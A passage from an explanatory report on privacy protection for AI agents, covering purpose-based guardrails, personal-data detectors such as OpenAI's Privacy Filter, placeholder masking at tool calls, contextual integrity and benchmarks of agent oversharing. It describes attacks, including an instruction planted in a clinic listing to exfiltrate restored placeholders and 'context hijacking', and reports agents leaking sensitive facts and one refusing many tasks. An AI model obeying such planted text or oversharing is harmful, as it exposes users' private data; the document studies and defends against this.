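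The prohibited list fails because the guard lets through any message that matches nothing on it. A hotel booking sent to the bank resembles no known attack, so a list of attacks gives the guard no reason to stop it. The developer could add hotel bookings to the list, but would then have to add recipes, homework, poems and everything else that a bank doesn't do. An allowed list can be short because it only has to cover what the bank's assistant does, and the guard blocks any message that doesn't match it.

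Using both lists caught the most bad messages, but it more than doubled the share of harmless ones blocked. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the traffic. If 10 of every 1,000 messages are bad, a guard using only the refined allowed list would block about 36 harmless messages per 1,000 and miss about one bad message in every 2,000 messages overall. Adding the prohibited list would block about 45 more harmless messages per 1,000, or around 170 for each additional bad message caught. That is probably too many for a customer service agent, but it might be acceptable for an agent that can move large sums of money.

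An allowed list is most useful for an agent with a narrow job. The physiotherapy assistant reads mail, books appointments and writes to anyone its user specifies, so an accurate list of its purposes would cover much of what anyone might ask and leave the guard much less to exclude.

### How far the results can be trusted

Pal and colleagues based the test's labels on the same lists of allowed purposes that they gave to the guard, which favours the allowed list. The scores therefore measure how well the model applies a list, not whether the list is right. If the team had forgotten a legitimate purpose, blocking customers who asked for it would count as correct.

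The team also refined the list by rewording it to fix its mistakes on the test itself, where it had wrongly approved or blocked messages. This could raise the score without improving the guard. To check for this, they split the messages into two halves, refined the list using errors from one half and tested it on the other. The first list was 92.4% accurate on the half used for the revision, and the refined list was 96.0% accurate on the other half. Detection of out-of-scope messages rose from 81.5% to 93.6%. In a three-way split, accuracy rose from 91.9% to 96.1% after one revision and to 96.7% after a second. The second revision reduced wrong approvals from 5.1% to 2.7% but increased false blocks from 2.7% to 3.9%.

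So the improvement doesn't come from memorising particular messages. However, the halves share their sources. One language model generated much of the set, and the attacks came mostly from templates with interchangeable names, addresses and amounts. A held-out half therefore contains new messages of familiar kinds, and real users may ask for things that neither half includes. Uber reports that in production the guardrail blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate messages and allows fewer than 2% of the messages it should block, but doesn't give the number of cases behind these rates.

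In another experiment, the team had several leading models attack the guardrail over multiple turns. The attackers did best when they had the exact text of the allowed list, but the guardrail still blocked more than 85% of attacks by the most capable attacker. Knowing which model the guardrail ran on gave them no additional advantage. These results may overstate how well the guardrail works, because the attacking models' own safety training led them to refuse to write between 17% and 71% of the first-turn attacks.

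These tests all involve a malicious or wayward user typing messages to the agent. They don't cover prompt injection or the agent's tool calls. The four assistants take their job descriptions from AgentDojo, but the team didn't run AgentDojo's tools or its prompt injection attacks. The results are therefore no evidence that Persona Guardrail would stop instructions in a clinic's listing from hijacking the physiotherapy assistant. The guardrail doesn't check tool calls, but the team plans to extend it to them.

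### What the text leaves out

Suppose the user tells the physiotherapy assistant, "Send the doctor's letter to Sam." This is a sensible way to prepare for the appointment if Sam is the physiotherapist, but it discloses the diagnosis if Sam is the manager. A guard that scores only the words will give both requests the same score, so no threshold can separate them.

Reading the letter as well doesn't solve the problem. Llama Guard's privacy category covers sensitive, nonpublic information that could undermine someone's security, and Qwen3Guard's covers the unauthorised disclosure of medical records. The letter contains the same medical details whoever receives it, and nothing in it shows whether this disclosure is authorised. A list of allowed purposes doesn't help either if it includes sending documents to the user's contacts. A run-time policy could prohibit sending health information to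 an employer, but the guard would still need information identifying Sam as the employer, which is probably in the user's contacts or an old email.

Showing the guard the tool call would at least give it the recipient's address, but a guard trained on conversation may misinterpret the call. In tests described in Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, two general-purpose judge models did poorly at recognising faulty tool calls.

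Whether a request is safe also depends on whose file it is. "Send me the salary spreadsheet" is a routine request from the payroll manager who maintains the file, but the same request from a colleague whose assistant happens to have access to the folder could expose everyone's pay.

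## Finding and masking personal data

A privacy filter finds personal data in a text so that the harness can remove or replace it. This is simpler than deciding who may receive the data, which is left to other checks. Whether a salary spreadsheet is safe to send depends on who asks for it, but the names and account numbers in it are personal data in either case.

### What patterns catch and miss

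The simplest filters search for fixed formats. Suppose the doctor's email in the physiotherapy task contains these lines:

> Maria Lind, born 3 May 1988, has a torn meniscus. Write to her at maria.lind@example.com. Referral number: 4111 1111 1111 1111.

A pattern for email addresses matches an @ sign with a plausible name before it and a domain after it, and it finds the address here. A pattern for card numbers matches a run of 13 to 19 digits. The filter then applies the Luhn check, which doubles every second digit from the right, adds up all the digits and tests whether the total is a multiple of 10. Genuine card numbers pass, and about nine in ten random numbers fail. The referral number happens to give a total of 30, so the filter masks it as a card number. It misses the patient's name, date of birth and diagnosis.

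A developer could add a pattern for dates, but it would mask appointments as well as birthdays. Names have no fixed format. A demonstration tool on Olejnik's blog masks the email address, phone number and card number in a message that begins "Hi, I'm Cecille", but leaves the name unmasked.

Patterns remain a good choice for data with a rigid format. In a Russian-language test in *GLiNER Guard* (2026), rules alone scored an F1 of 100 on email addresses and 95.5 on bank cards. But they ignore context. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) specify that their detector should ignore a number formatted like a card number if the text calls it an order number, and should flag the four digits in "My credit card number ends in 4327", which no card pattern would match.

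Presidio, an open-source framework that began at Microsoft, finds personal data using patterns and a model that recognises names. In *Mind the Gap*, Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026) tested it on 100 tidy texts and 560 messy ones, which had typing errors, abbreviations, missing punctuation or mixed languages. Presidio found every US Social Security number in both sets, but its recall, the share of the personal data it found, fell from 90% on the tidy texts to 70% on the messy ones for card numbers, and from 72.5% to 45.7% for places. The results for places may be too low because the software that generated the texts invented towns such as Kellieborough. A small general-purpose language model, Qwen2.5-3B, scored higher overall on the messy texts, but it missed 22% of people's names, compared with Presidio's 5%, and its output was unusable for 14 texts.

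### How Privacy Filter labels a text

OpenAI released Privacy Filter in April 2026. Anyone can download it, and it is small enough to run on a laptop, so text doesn't have to leave the user's machine to be filtered. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model began as a text generator, which reads from left to right and predicts the next token. OpenAI replaced its output layer with one that classifies tokens, let each token draw on the text on both sides, and trained the modified model on labelled examples. The filter labels a whole text in one pass, whereas a generator needs a pass for every token it writes.

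The model has 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers it learned in training, but uses only about 50 million of them for each token. Each of its eight layers contains 128 small networks, called experts, and sends each token to four of them. The model can process up to 128,000 tokens at once, but within a layer each token draws directly on only the 128 tokens on either side.

Privacy Filter looks for eight categories of data: people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Most cover only private individuals, so the filter should leave a company's phone number unmasked. None covers health, so "torn meniscus" would stay in the doctor's email.

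A label also has to show where each piece of data starts and stops. For every category there are four boundary tags: B for the beginning of a span, I for inside it, E for its end and S for a span of a single token. With O for background text, that makes 8 × 4 + 1 = 33 classes. Treating each word as one token, the correct labels for a short sentence are:

| Book | Maria | Lind | , | born | 3 | May | 1988 | . |
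|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | B-person | E-person | O | O | B-date | I-date | E-date | O |

If the sentence gave only the first name, "Maria" would get S-person.

### Choosing the best sequence of labels

The model outputs 33 scores for each token. A program could take the highest-scoring label for each token separately, but the chosen labels might not fit together. Suppose the model produced these invented probabilities for the patient's name:

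| Token | O | B-person | E-person | S-person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Lind | 0.15 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

Chosen separately, the highest-scoring labels are S for "Maria" and E for "Lind". This sequence is invalid because E can only close a span that B has opened. A program that discarded the stray E would mask "Maria" and leave "Lind" visible. Privacy Filter uses a Viterbi decoder, which compares whole sequences and excludes invalid ones. B followed by E scores 0.45 × 0.80 = 0.36. The best valid alternative, S followed by O, scores 0.50 × 0.15 = 0.075, so the decoder masks the full name.

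The real decoder adds scores instead of multiplying probabilities. For a text of n tokens with labels y₁ to yₙ, it finds the labels that maximise

score(y) = start(y₁) + Σ mₜ(yₜ) + Σ c(yₜ₋₁, yₜ) + end(yₙ),

where mₜ(yₜ) is the model's score for a label at token t and c is the score for moving from one label to the next. The nine-token sentence above has 33⁹ possible sequences, about 46 trillion. The decoder doesn't list them. It works from left to right and keeps, for each label the current token could have, only the best sequence that ends in that label. This takes at most 33 × 33 = 1,089 comparisons per token.

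Developers can change six decoder settings that make it easier or harder to stay in background text, start a span, continue one or close it. Suppose the model gives "May" a probability of 0.6 of being background and 0.4 of being a name. By default, the decoder doesn't mask it. If a bonus for starting spans doubles the name score to 0.8, the decoder masks the word, which is useful if May is the patient's sister. But the same bonus would mask any harmless word with the same scores, perhaps the month in "call back in May". As with a guard model's threshold, settings that catch more personal data also produce more false alarms.

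The settings can't add or redefine a category. Unlike gpt-oss-safeguard, Privacy Filter learned its definitions in training, so a developer who wants it to mask diagnoses would have to train it further.

### Results in the model card

De Bourcy and colleagues report these results for individual tokens. Precision is the share of flagged tokens that really are personal data.

| Test set | Contents | Precision | Recall | F1 |
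|---|---|---|---|---|
| PII-Masking-300k, original labels | Synthetic text in six languages | 94.0% | 98.0% | 96.0 |
| PII-Masking-300k, corrected labels | The same | 96.8% | 98.1% | 97.4 |
| CredData, original labels | Computer code containing passwords and keys | 74.7% | 96.5% | 84.2 |
| CredData, corrected labels | The same | 75.0% | 96.5% | 84.4 |
| SPY | Synthetic legal and medical questions | 41.4% | 79.5% | 54.5 |
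| SPY, after training on a tenth of its training data | The same | 96.3% | 96.0% | 96.2 |

OpenAI corrected the labels because many of the filter's apparent false alarms on PII-Masking-300k were personal data that the dataset's makers had failed to label. It used a language model, GPT-5.4, to review these cases, and the model flagged about 10,000 spans as missing a label. Human reviewers checked 100 of these and agreed with every one. OpenAI also reviewed labelled data that the filter had missed, but there GPT-5.4's judgements matched those of people only 85% of the time, so it left those labels unchanged. The correction could therefore only raise the filter's score. It is probably fair in itself, but a rival detector would need its own false alarms reviewed before anyone could compare its score with the filter's 97.4. The "original" labels had also already gone through an automatic clean-up.

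The filter scores low on SPY for a different reason. SPY treats only the question's author as a person to protect, so every other name that the filter masks counts as an error. A little training on SPY's own examples teaches the filter this rule.

The card's harder tests show how much the filter depends on nearby words. OpenAI generated short English sentences in which a clue such as "my home landline number" came before the data, came after it or was missing. Overall recall was 86.3% with the clue first, 70.5% with the clue last and 58.4% with no clue. Recall for phone numbers fell from 91.9% to 57.4% and then 31.8%. Recall for addresses was 41.4% at best. Email signatures often contain a phone number and an address with no such clue.

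Unusual formats also reduced recall, to 63.1% when extra spaces broke up the data and 67.4% when the writer spelled digits as words. In another test, the text defined a code word ("marigold" means my electricity account number) and gave the number much later. The filter found fewer of these numbers as the distance between the definition and the number grew. OpenAI suspects that training included too few such examples, but the design may also contribute. If every layer has the same 128-token reach, eight layers can carry information at most 1,024 tokens in each direction.

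Results also vary by language. On synthetic text in 13 languages outside PII-Masking-300k, F1 ranged from 75.8 for Hausa to 93.3 for Portuguese. On short sentences with the clue first, recall in 11 languages ranged from 71.5% for Turkish to 82.1% for Korean. English recall was higher on both of the card's figures, which are 95.6% in this comparison and 86.3% in the earlier one, although both comparisons seem to use the same 1,181 sentences.

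### Independent comparisons

*OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) tested the filter on 32 text datasets without further training. The table gives F1 scores on six English datasets, where a detector had to find the exact start and end of each item. GLiNER is a smaller model that takes a list of categories as input, and GPT-4o is a large general-purpose model from 2024.

| Test set | Privacy Filter | Presidio | GLiNER | GPT-4o |
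|---|---|---|---|---|
| PII-Masking-300k | 85.5 | 43.1 | 57.7 | 54.3 |
| Nemotron-PII | 55.9 | 43.8 | 53.8 | 47.8 |
| Kiji (customer support) | 59.6 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 42.0 |
| Gretel (finance) | 55.4 | 38.8 | 50.2 | 57.6 |
| SPY (medical) | 46.4 | 27.3 | 49.8 | 70.2 |
| SPY (legal) | 45.3 | 28.5 | 50.2 | 58.7 |

Privacy Filter beat Presidio on all six tests. But its score on PII-Masking-300k, the dataset OpenAI chose for its headline figure, was about 26 points higher than its next-best score. On the other tests, it tended to mask too much. On the medical questions, it found 81.8% of the labelled data, but only 32.4% of what it masked counted as correct, partly because SPY's labels are narrow.

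Uppala also reports much lower scores outside the Latin alphabet, with F1 scores for names of 3.8 in Farsi and 2.7 in Ukrainian. OpenAI's synthetic tests gave 87.8 for Arabic and 89.5 for Russian. The choice of text may partly explain the difference, since Uppala used news and encyclopedias, where many names probably belong to public figures whom the filter should ignore. Even in Latin-script languages, the filter averaged only 21.2 on this material. The gap between scripts is still a good reason to test the filter on local text before relying on it.

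Some of the disagreement between tests comes from the labels. Hsu and Berlin, who work at Cisco, found that one dataset labels the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, though nothing in the sentence mentions a passport. They relabelled two datasets using detailed written definitions. Their own detector found 90.9% of driving licence numbers under the new labels and 30.6% under the old ones, though its output was the same. They also set each detector's threshold so that it raised a false alarm for a given category in at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. With their labels, Privacy Filter found about 99% of email addresses in both datasets, and 94.8% of phone numbers in one and 86.6% in the other. Cisco's much smaller model found 90.4% and 99.5% of the phone numbers, but it had an advantage because it was trained on labels that followed the same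 definitions.

All of these scores count individual items or short texts, but a user cares whether a whole document is free of personal data. In *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, Beskorovainyi (2026) generated 1,000 British-style contracts, letters, staff records and medical summaries, with about 26 items of personal data in each. If its misses were independent, a detector with 98% recall would miss at least one item in about 41% of such documents (1 − 0.98²⁶ ≈ 0.41). It would need a recall of about 99.92% to leave data in no more than 2% of them.

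The detectors did worse than that, with Presidio leaving at least one complete item visible in 61.1% of the documents and Privacy Filter in 81.1%. Most of Privacy Filter's failures involved names of organisations, for which it has no category. Not counting those names, it left an item visible in 33.0%. Beskorovainyi's own tool, which builds on an existing detector, reduced the figure to 0.2%, partly by masking every later mention of a name it had already found. He measured this on documents from the same generator he used to develop the tool, and he didn't test it on real documents.

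Real text may well be harder. John Snow Labs tested Privacy Filter on real clinical notes and reports a recall of 64% and an F1 of 55. The company sells a competing product for medical records, so it had an obvious interest in a low score, but clinical notes are closer to the doctor's email than most of the public test sets are. Detectors can also miss more in long texts. Gear Live (2026) cites Perplexity's own figures for the detector that decides what its assistant keeps on the user's device. Its recall fell from about 97% on short passages to 69% on documents of more than 10,000 characters.

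### Deleting, labelling and replacing

After a filter finds a span, the surrounding program determines what happens to it. The example below assumes the filter found both names in "Dr Amir Patel referred Maria Lind."

| Treatment | Result | What the main model loses |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | "Dr referred." | Who was involved, and often the grammar |
| Type label | "Dr [PERSON] referred [PERSON]." | Which person is which |
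| Numbered placeholder | "Dr [PERSON_1] referred [PERSON_2]." | The names themselves |
| Realistic stand-in | "Dr Owen Reid referred Clara Holt." | The names, without any sign that they are false |

Deletion and plain type labels suit text that nobody needs to restore, such as logs. OpenAI's announcement of Privacy Filter shows a masked business email in which the recipient, Jordan, and the sender, Maya Chen, both become [PRIVATE_PERSON]. The date of a product launch, which isn't obviously private, becomes [PRIVATE_DATE], so a reader can no longer tell when the launch is.

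Numbered placeholders and stand-ins can be reversed. The program keeps a table linking each replacement to the original value, uses the same replacement each time the value appears, and restores the originals in the model's answer. Stand-ins read more naturally, and some can preserve relationships between values. For example, *Veil-Then-Reveal* (2026) shifts dates by a secret number of days. If the main model calculates a follow-up date two weeks after a shifted date, reversing the shift gives the correct date. But unless the shift is a multiple of seven days, a Thursday appointment will fall on a different weekday in the text the model reads.

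Restoration fails when the main model changes a placeholder. The program in *PromptGraph* (2026) leaves a placeholder unresolved if the model has altered or invented it, because guessing could put one person's data in another's place. Beskorovainyi tested restoration by having two small models write summaries and reply letters from masked documents. In English, his tool failed to restore one placeholder in 760 answers. In Russian, it correctly restored about 95% of the placeholders for names, and most of the errors were surnames in the wrong grammatical form. The models also sometimes invented placeholders, such as one for a second organisation when the document named only one.

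### Restoring data at the tool call

A chatbot's answer goes back to the user, so the program can restore the masked personal data at the end. An agent acts in the middle of the task and may need the real data before then. For example, a clinic can't book an appointment for [PERSON_1] because it needs the patient's real name and date of birth.

Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* describes a solution. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect agents to tools, and the MCP client is the part of the harness that passes data between them. The client replaces personal data in a tool result before the main model reads it, then looks up the original values when the main model uses the placeholders in another tool call. Anthropic's example moves customers' contact details from a spreadsheet to a sales database without showing them to the main model. Applied to the physiotherapy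 task, it would work like this:

| Event | What the main model reads or writes | What passes through the tool |
|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | [PERSON_1], born [DATE_1], has a torn meniscus | Maria Lind, born 3 May 1988, has a torn meniscus |
| The assistant submits the form | Name: [PERSON_1]; date of birth: [DATE_1] | Name: Maria Lind; date of birth: 3 May 1988 |
| The clinic confirms | [PERSON_1] is booked for 10 on Thursday | Maria Lind is booked for 10 on Thursday |

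This works well when the main model only has to copy a value, but less well when it has to work with the value's contents. If the form has separate boxes for day, month and year, the model can't divide [DATE_1] between them. If the clinic charges less for patients over 65, the model can't determine which price applies. The harness would need a small tool for each such task, or would have to reveal the date.

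The client also restores real values for every recipient unless a developer restricts it. If the main model put [DATE_1] in the message to the manager, a simple lookup would fill in the real date of birth there too. An attacker could exploit this by planting an instruction in a clinic's listing that tells the assistant to enter every placeholder it has into a comments box. The attacker would then receive the real values, even though the main model never read them. Anthropic suggests fixed rules on where data may flow, for example allowing the client to restore a date of birth only in a call to the clinic's booking form.

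The table of original values is itself sensitive, because it gathers personal data from many messages into one place, sorted by type. Beskorovainyi's tool encrypts the table and keeps it on the user's machine. *Veil-Then-Reveal* also keeps it on the device and discards it when the session ends, which limits what a thief could take. But an assistant that resumed the booking a week later would then find [PERSON_1] in its notes and have no way to recover the name. The harness's own logs also need careful handling, because a record of the form as the clinic received it contains everything the filter removed.

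### What the model card rules out

De Bourcy and colleagues write that Privacy Filter does not guarantee anonymity, legal compliance or safety. They warn against assuming that whatever the filter leaves unmasked is safe to release, and against using the default settings without testing them on the text in question. For medical, legal, financial, personnel, educational and government work, they advise keeping a way for people to review the results, since the filter can expose someone by missing a name or mask a fact that a reviewer needs.

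Even a perfect detector of names and numbers wouldn't make a text anonymous. If the doctor's email described its patient as the first cellist of the city orchestra, anyone who knew the orchestra could identify her, even with every name masked. Beskorovainyi's leak figures exclude such clues, so they understate how often a reader could identify someone.

Masking can also remove the wrong information. Suppose the assistant drafts this message to the manager: "Maria Lind will be out on Thursday to have a torn meniscus treated." Privacy Filter would probably mask the name, which the manager already knows, and leave the diagnosis.

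## Deciding whether a disclosure is appropriate

The clinic needs Maria Lind's diagnosis on its form to book the right treatment, but her manager only needs to know that she will be out on Thursday. A better detector wouldn't be enough to keep the diagnosis out of the message to her manager, because whether it is appropriate to disclose depends on who receives it.

### Contextual integrity

Most research on this problem uses contextual integrity, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. It defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information rather than as secrecy. Nissenbaum's *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* describes a flow by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information and the transmission principle. Privacy in Context's *Interactive Glossary* defines the subject as the person the information is about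 and the transmission principle as the condition governing the flow. The norms of a setting, such as healthcare or work, determine which combinations of these parameters are acceptable.

| Parameter | Form sent to the clinic | Message sent to the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Maria as a patient, through her assistant | Maria as an employee, through her assistant |
| Recipient | The clinic that will treat her | Her manager |
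| Subject | Maria | Maria |
| Type of information | Diagnosis | Diagnosis |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, for use in her treatment | As notice of an absence, without her consent to share medical details |

A privacy filter detects the subject and the type of information, which are the same in both columns. The terms can also change while the recipient stays the same. If Maria asked the assistant to explain to her manager that she wanted a different desk because of her knee, it would be appropriate to include the diagnosis.

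*PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger et al., 2026) describes three ways an agent can disclose too much. It can include the protected fact or too much detail. It can reach too wide an audience, for example by putting the reason for an absence in a shared calendar. Or it can give the recipient enough to work out something it didn't state. In one trial, an agenda that mentioned "remediation actions" revealed a confidential audit to the manager under review. A message telling Maria's manager that she will be at a knee clinic would have a similar effect.

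### How often agents overshare

PrivacyLens, an influential benchmark from 2024, gave a model all the background at once and judged only its final action. Newer tests make the agent find the information itself.

Staab and colleagues built PrivacyBench, a benchmark of 5,873 tasks in simulated mail, calendar and notes, arranged in sequences of four to eight. Each sensitive fact has a hidden list of people who may know it, and the agent can always finish the task without telling anyone else. One model judges whether the agent leaked anything, and another judges whether it did the task. Without a defence, six agents leaked in 10.5% to 31.9% of tasks, while their average completion scores were between 85% and 97%. Between 86% and 92% of the leaks came in tasks where the agent achieved the user's goal, so a user who checked only the result would have had little reason to suspect a leak.

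*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 936 tasks across 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack and WhatsApp. The table shows six of the 12 agents tested.

| Model and harness | Tasks completed | Tasks with a leak, one run | Tasks with a leak in any of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
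| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Kimi K3, OpenClaw | 98.2% | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

These rates don't estimate how often agents leak in everyday use, because the researchers worded the instructions to encourage oversharing, for example by requesting a self-contained briefing, and kept only tasks in which another agent had already leaked. The comparison between agents is more informative. All of them completed nearly every task, so an agent's completion rate is almost no guide to its discretion, and the same model leaked 11 percentage points more often in one harness than in another.

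The agents leaked less of the data that looks sensitive. On average they leaked 17.1% of the protected credit card details and 29.4% of the Social Security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. This limits how much privacy filters can help, because they are best at finding formatted numbers, which agents already tend to protect.

Long-term memory gives an assistant more to disclose. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) uses ten fictional people with about 147 remembered facts each. A model received all of a person's memories and wrote five messages for each of about 46 purposes, such as negotiating a lease. The violation rate is the share of facts that appeared in at least one message where they didn't belong. Completeness is the average share of necessary facts that a message included.

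| Model | Violations | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

All of these models are now old, and the violation rate can only rise as a model writes more messages. The kind of mistake they made is still useful to know about. The models usually chose the right subject but gave too much detail about it. For example, a message telling a company's benefits office about a divorce included the court's case number.

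### Giving the agent only what the task needs

One defence is to keep unnecessary data away from the main model. Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *AirGapAgent*, split an assistant into two parts. A minimiser M reads the user's task t, all the user's data U and a general privacy preference d, such as "share only what the task requires". It outputs a smaller set of data:

U_min = M(t, U, d).

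A second model then talks to the outside party and sees only U_min. The minimiser finishes before that conversation starts, so nothing the outside party writes can influence the minimiser.

The researchers designed the minimiser to stop an attack they call context hijacking, in which the outsider invents a situation that would justify a disclosure. In their example, a restaurant taking a booking claims that aliens will attack Earth unless the assistant reveals the user's age. An ordinary Gemini Ultra agent protected 94% of private data, but one such message reduced this to 45%. With the minimiser, the agent protected 97%. An attacker could still obtain anything in U_min, but not the rest of the user's data.

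The minimiser has to predict what the task will require. If a doctor asks a reasonable question that the minimiser didn't predict, the agent has to ask the user for permission. The experiment also used data that was more structured than a mailbox, with 26 labelled fields for each user, such as age and allergies.

The physiotherapy task shows another weakness. A minimiser that ran once for the whole task would keep the diagnosis because the clinic needs it, so the main model would have the diagnosis in its prompt when it wrote to the manager. A developer could run the minimiser separately for each recipient, but would also need a separate prompt for each message.

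The harness must also remove the agent's access to whatever the minimiser left out. *GapLeak* (2026) found that agents lacking information they need may turn to sources they aren't authorised to use, and that manipulated instructions on a website can then get them to disclose what they found. For example, an assistant with access to the whole mailbox could still search it for an insurance number.

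Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues (2025), in *AgentDAM*, compared filtering the data beforehand with other defences. Their 246 tasks used working copies of Reddit, the coding site GitLab and an online shop. The agent might have to fill in a contact form using a chat that also mentioned someone's illness. These are the results for GPT-4o when it read pages as text:

| Defence | Tasks with a leak | Tasks completed |
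|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4% | 43.5% |
| A model filters the user's data first | 15.9% | 39.0% |
| A model checks the agent's output | 15.4% | 37.4% |
| Privacy instructions with worked examples | 8.1% | 39.8% |

Each defence reduced leaks but also reduced the number of tasks completed. The instructions worked best, although GPT-4o was a weak web agent by current standards and a newer model might filter better.

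### Judging each message before it leaves

A model can recognise that a disclosure is inappropriate and still make it. When Zharmagambetov and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly whether it could share the irrelevant details, its privacy score was 91.5%, but as an agent it avoided leaks in only 63.8% of tasks. The paper compares the 91.5% with 45.5% instead, which appears to be the task completion rate. With the corrected figures, the gap is smaller for GPT-4o and reverses for both Llama models, which leaked less often as agents than their answers suggested. So asking a model to judge a disclosure separately probably helps some models more than others.

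*Privacy in Action* (2025) introduced PrivacyChecker, which makes that judgement explicit. A model reads the user's request, the tool results and the history, lists every flow of information they imply and decides whether each is appropriate. In the original design, the agent does this within its own prompt. *PiSAs* (2026) uses PrivacyChecker to check each outgoing message and remove disallowed information or make it less specific. Given the draft "Maria Lind will be out on Thursday to have a torn meniscus treated", it should keep the absence and remove the diagnosis.

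A gate that edits messages without information about the task can remove content the task requires. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested agents on 117 tasks in a simulated workspace with six applications, including a messenger and a calendar. For three of the agents, a separate model edited each draft without any information about the task. Leaks fell from 37.7% to 10.2% of tasks, but the share of outputs that included everything required also fell, from 63.3% to 22.5%.

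Goel and Gurevych got better results by having the agent name the recipient, and the norms appropriate to that recipient, before it wrote anything. Among attempted tasks, leaks fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, and the share of all tasks with the required content rose to 86.3%. Part of that rise may come from fewer refusals, since one of the three agents had originally refused 42% of the tasks. The experiment also doesn't show that outside checks are inherently worse, because the check it tested lacked information that a developer could have supplied.

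General instructions to protect privacy are less reliable. In PrivacyBench, telling agents to protect the user's privacy changed the share of leak-free tasks by at most 3.2 percentage points, and Gemini 3.8 Flash leaked more with the instruction. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that stricter wording made GPT-5 leak less but also share less of the necessary information.

PrivacyFlow, the defence that Staab and colleagues propose, judges the agent's plan before it acts:

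1. A model rates how sensitive the requested data is.
2. A planner lists the facts each recipient would receive, where they came from and what the recipient already knows.
3. Another model simulates what each recipient could deduce.
4. A checker compares the flows with the norms of their original setting.
5. A judge decides whether to execute the plan, block it or consult the user. It can also send the plan back with a request to leave something out or make it less precise.

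The table gives results for four of the six models. A sequence counts as leak-free only if none of its tasks leaked.

| Model | Leak-free sequences, without and with PrivacyFlow | Average completion score, without and with PrivacyFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.9%, 75.1% | 97.0%, 94.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.6%, 81.7% | 84.6%, 75.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.3%, 75.3% | 92.2%, 76.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 14.6%, 69.8% | 90.2%, 71.6% |

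The privacy gains were large, but three of these models also completed much less useful work. For GPT-5.4, the share of sequences that were both leak-free and fully complete fell from 26.8% to 19.2%. Gemini 3.8 Flash lost the least useful work, but PrivacyFlow made its average sequence take 3.9 times as long.

The researchers examined 200 of the leaks that remained with Gemini and found that half came from sending more detail than necessary, such as a full street address when the recipient only had to confirm a ZIP code. The harness also doesn't force the agent to follow the approved plan, so PrivacyFlow is weaker than a guardrail that can hold back a message.

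Consulting the user helps when permission is unclear, but agents differ widely in how often they do it. GPT-5.4 consulted the user on 89.4% of tasks and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 3.1%. In these tests, another model played the user and accepted most proposals. Real users consulted as often as GPT-5.4 did would probably stop reading the questions carefully, as Claude Code's users seem to have done with permission prompts.

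### Training the main model

Training aims to make the main model choose the right information to disclose without an extra check. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same task, a scoring method rates them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) combines reinforcement learning with explicit reasoning about context, and reports substantially less inappropriate disclosure on PrivacyLens after training on about 700 synthetic examples.

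The scoring method determines what the model learns. An earlier method, CI-RL, checks the answer for required and forbidden strings. If the forbidden string were "torn meniscus", a message about "surgery on my knee" would pass. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) instead used judgements from 599 people, who compared pairs of agents' messages, marked what each leaked or left out, and explained their choices. During training, a judge model used these comments as guidance when comparing new answers to the same task. Very short answers lost points because a model could otherwise avoid leaks by writing almost nothing.

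| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, ordinary prompt | Answers with a leak | Answers missing needed information | Answers with neither fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| After CI-RL | 38.3% | 61.5% | 21.9% |
| After training with human judgements | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |

Training with string matching reduced leaks partly by making the model withhold more, whereas training with human judgements reduced both leaks and excessive withholding. The result is still poor for an assistant with access to someone's mail, and GPT-5.5 gave faultless answers 63.2% of the time without this training. The researchers deliberately chose difficult scenarios, keeping only those in which models had leaked information.

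The benefit may not last. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) shows that seemingly harmless further training can damage a model's sense of context. A model trained to be more helpful might mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application. Other agents can have a similar effect during use. In *Got a Secret?* (2026), agents became more likely to treat sensitive facts as shareable after seeing others disclose information. In both cases, the rules of a check outside the main model would at least stay the same.

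### Data protection law

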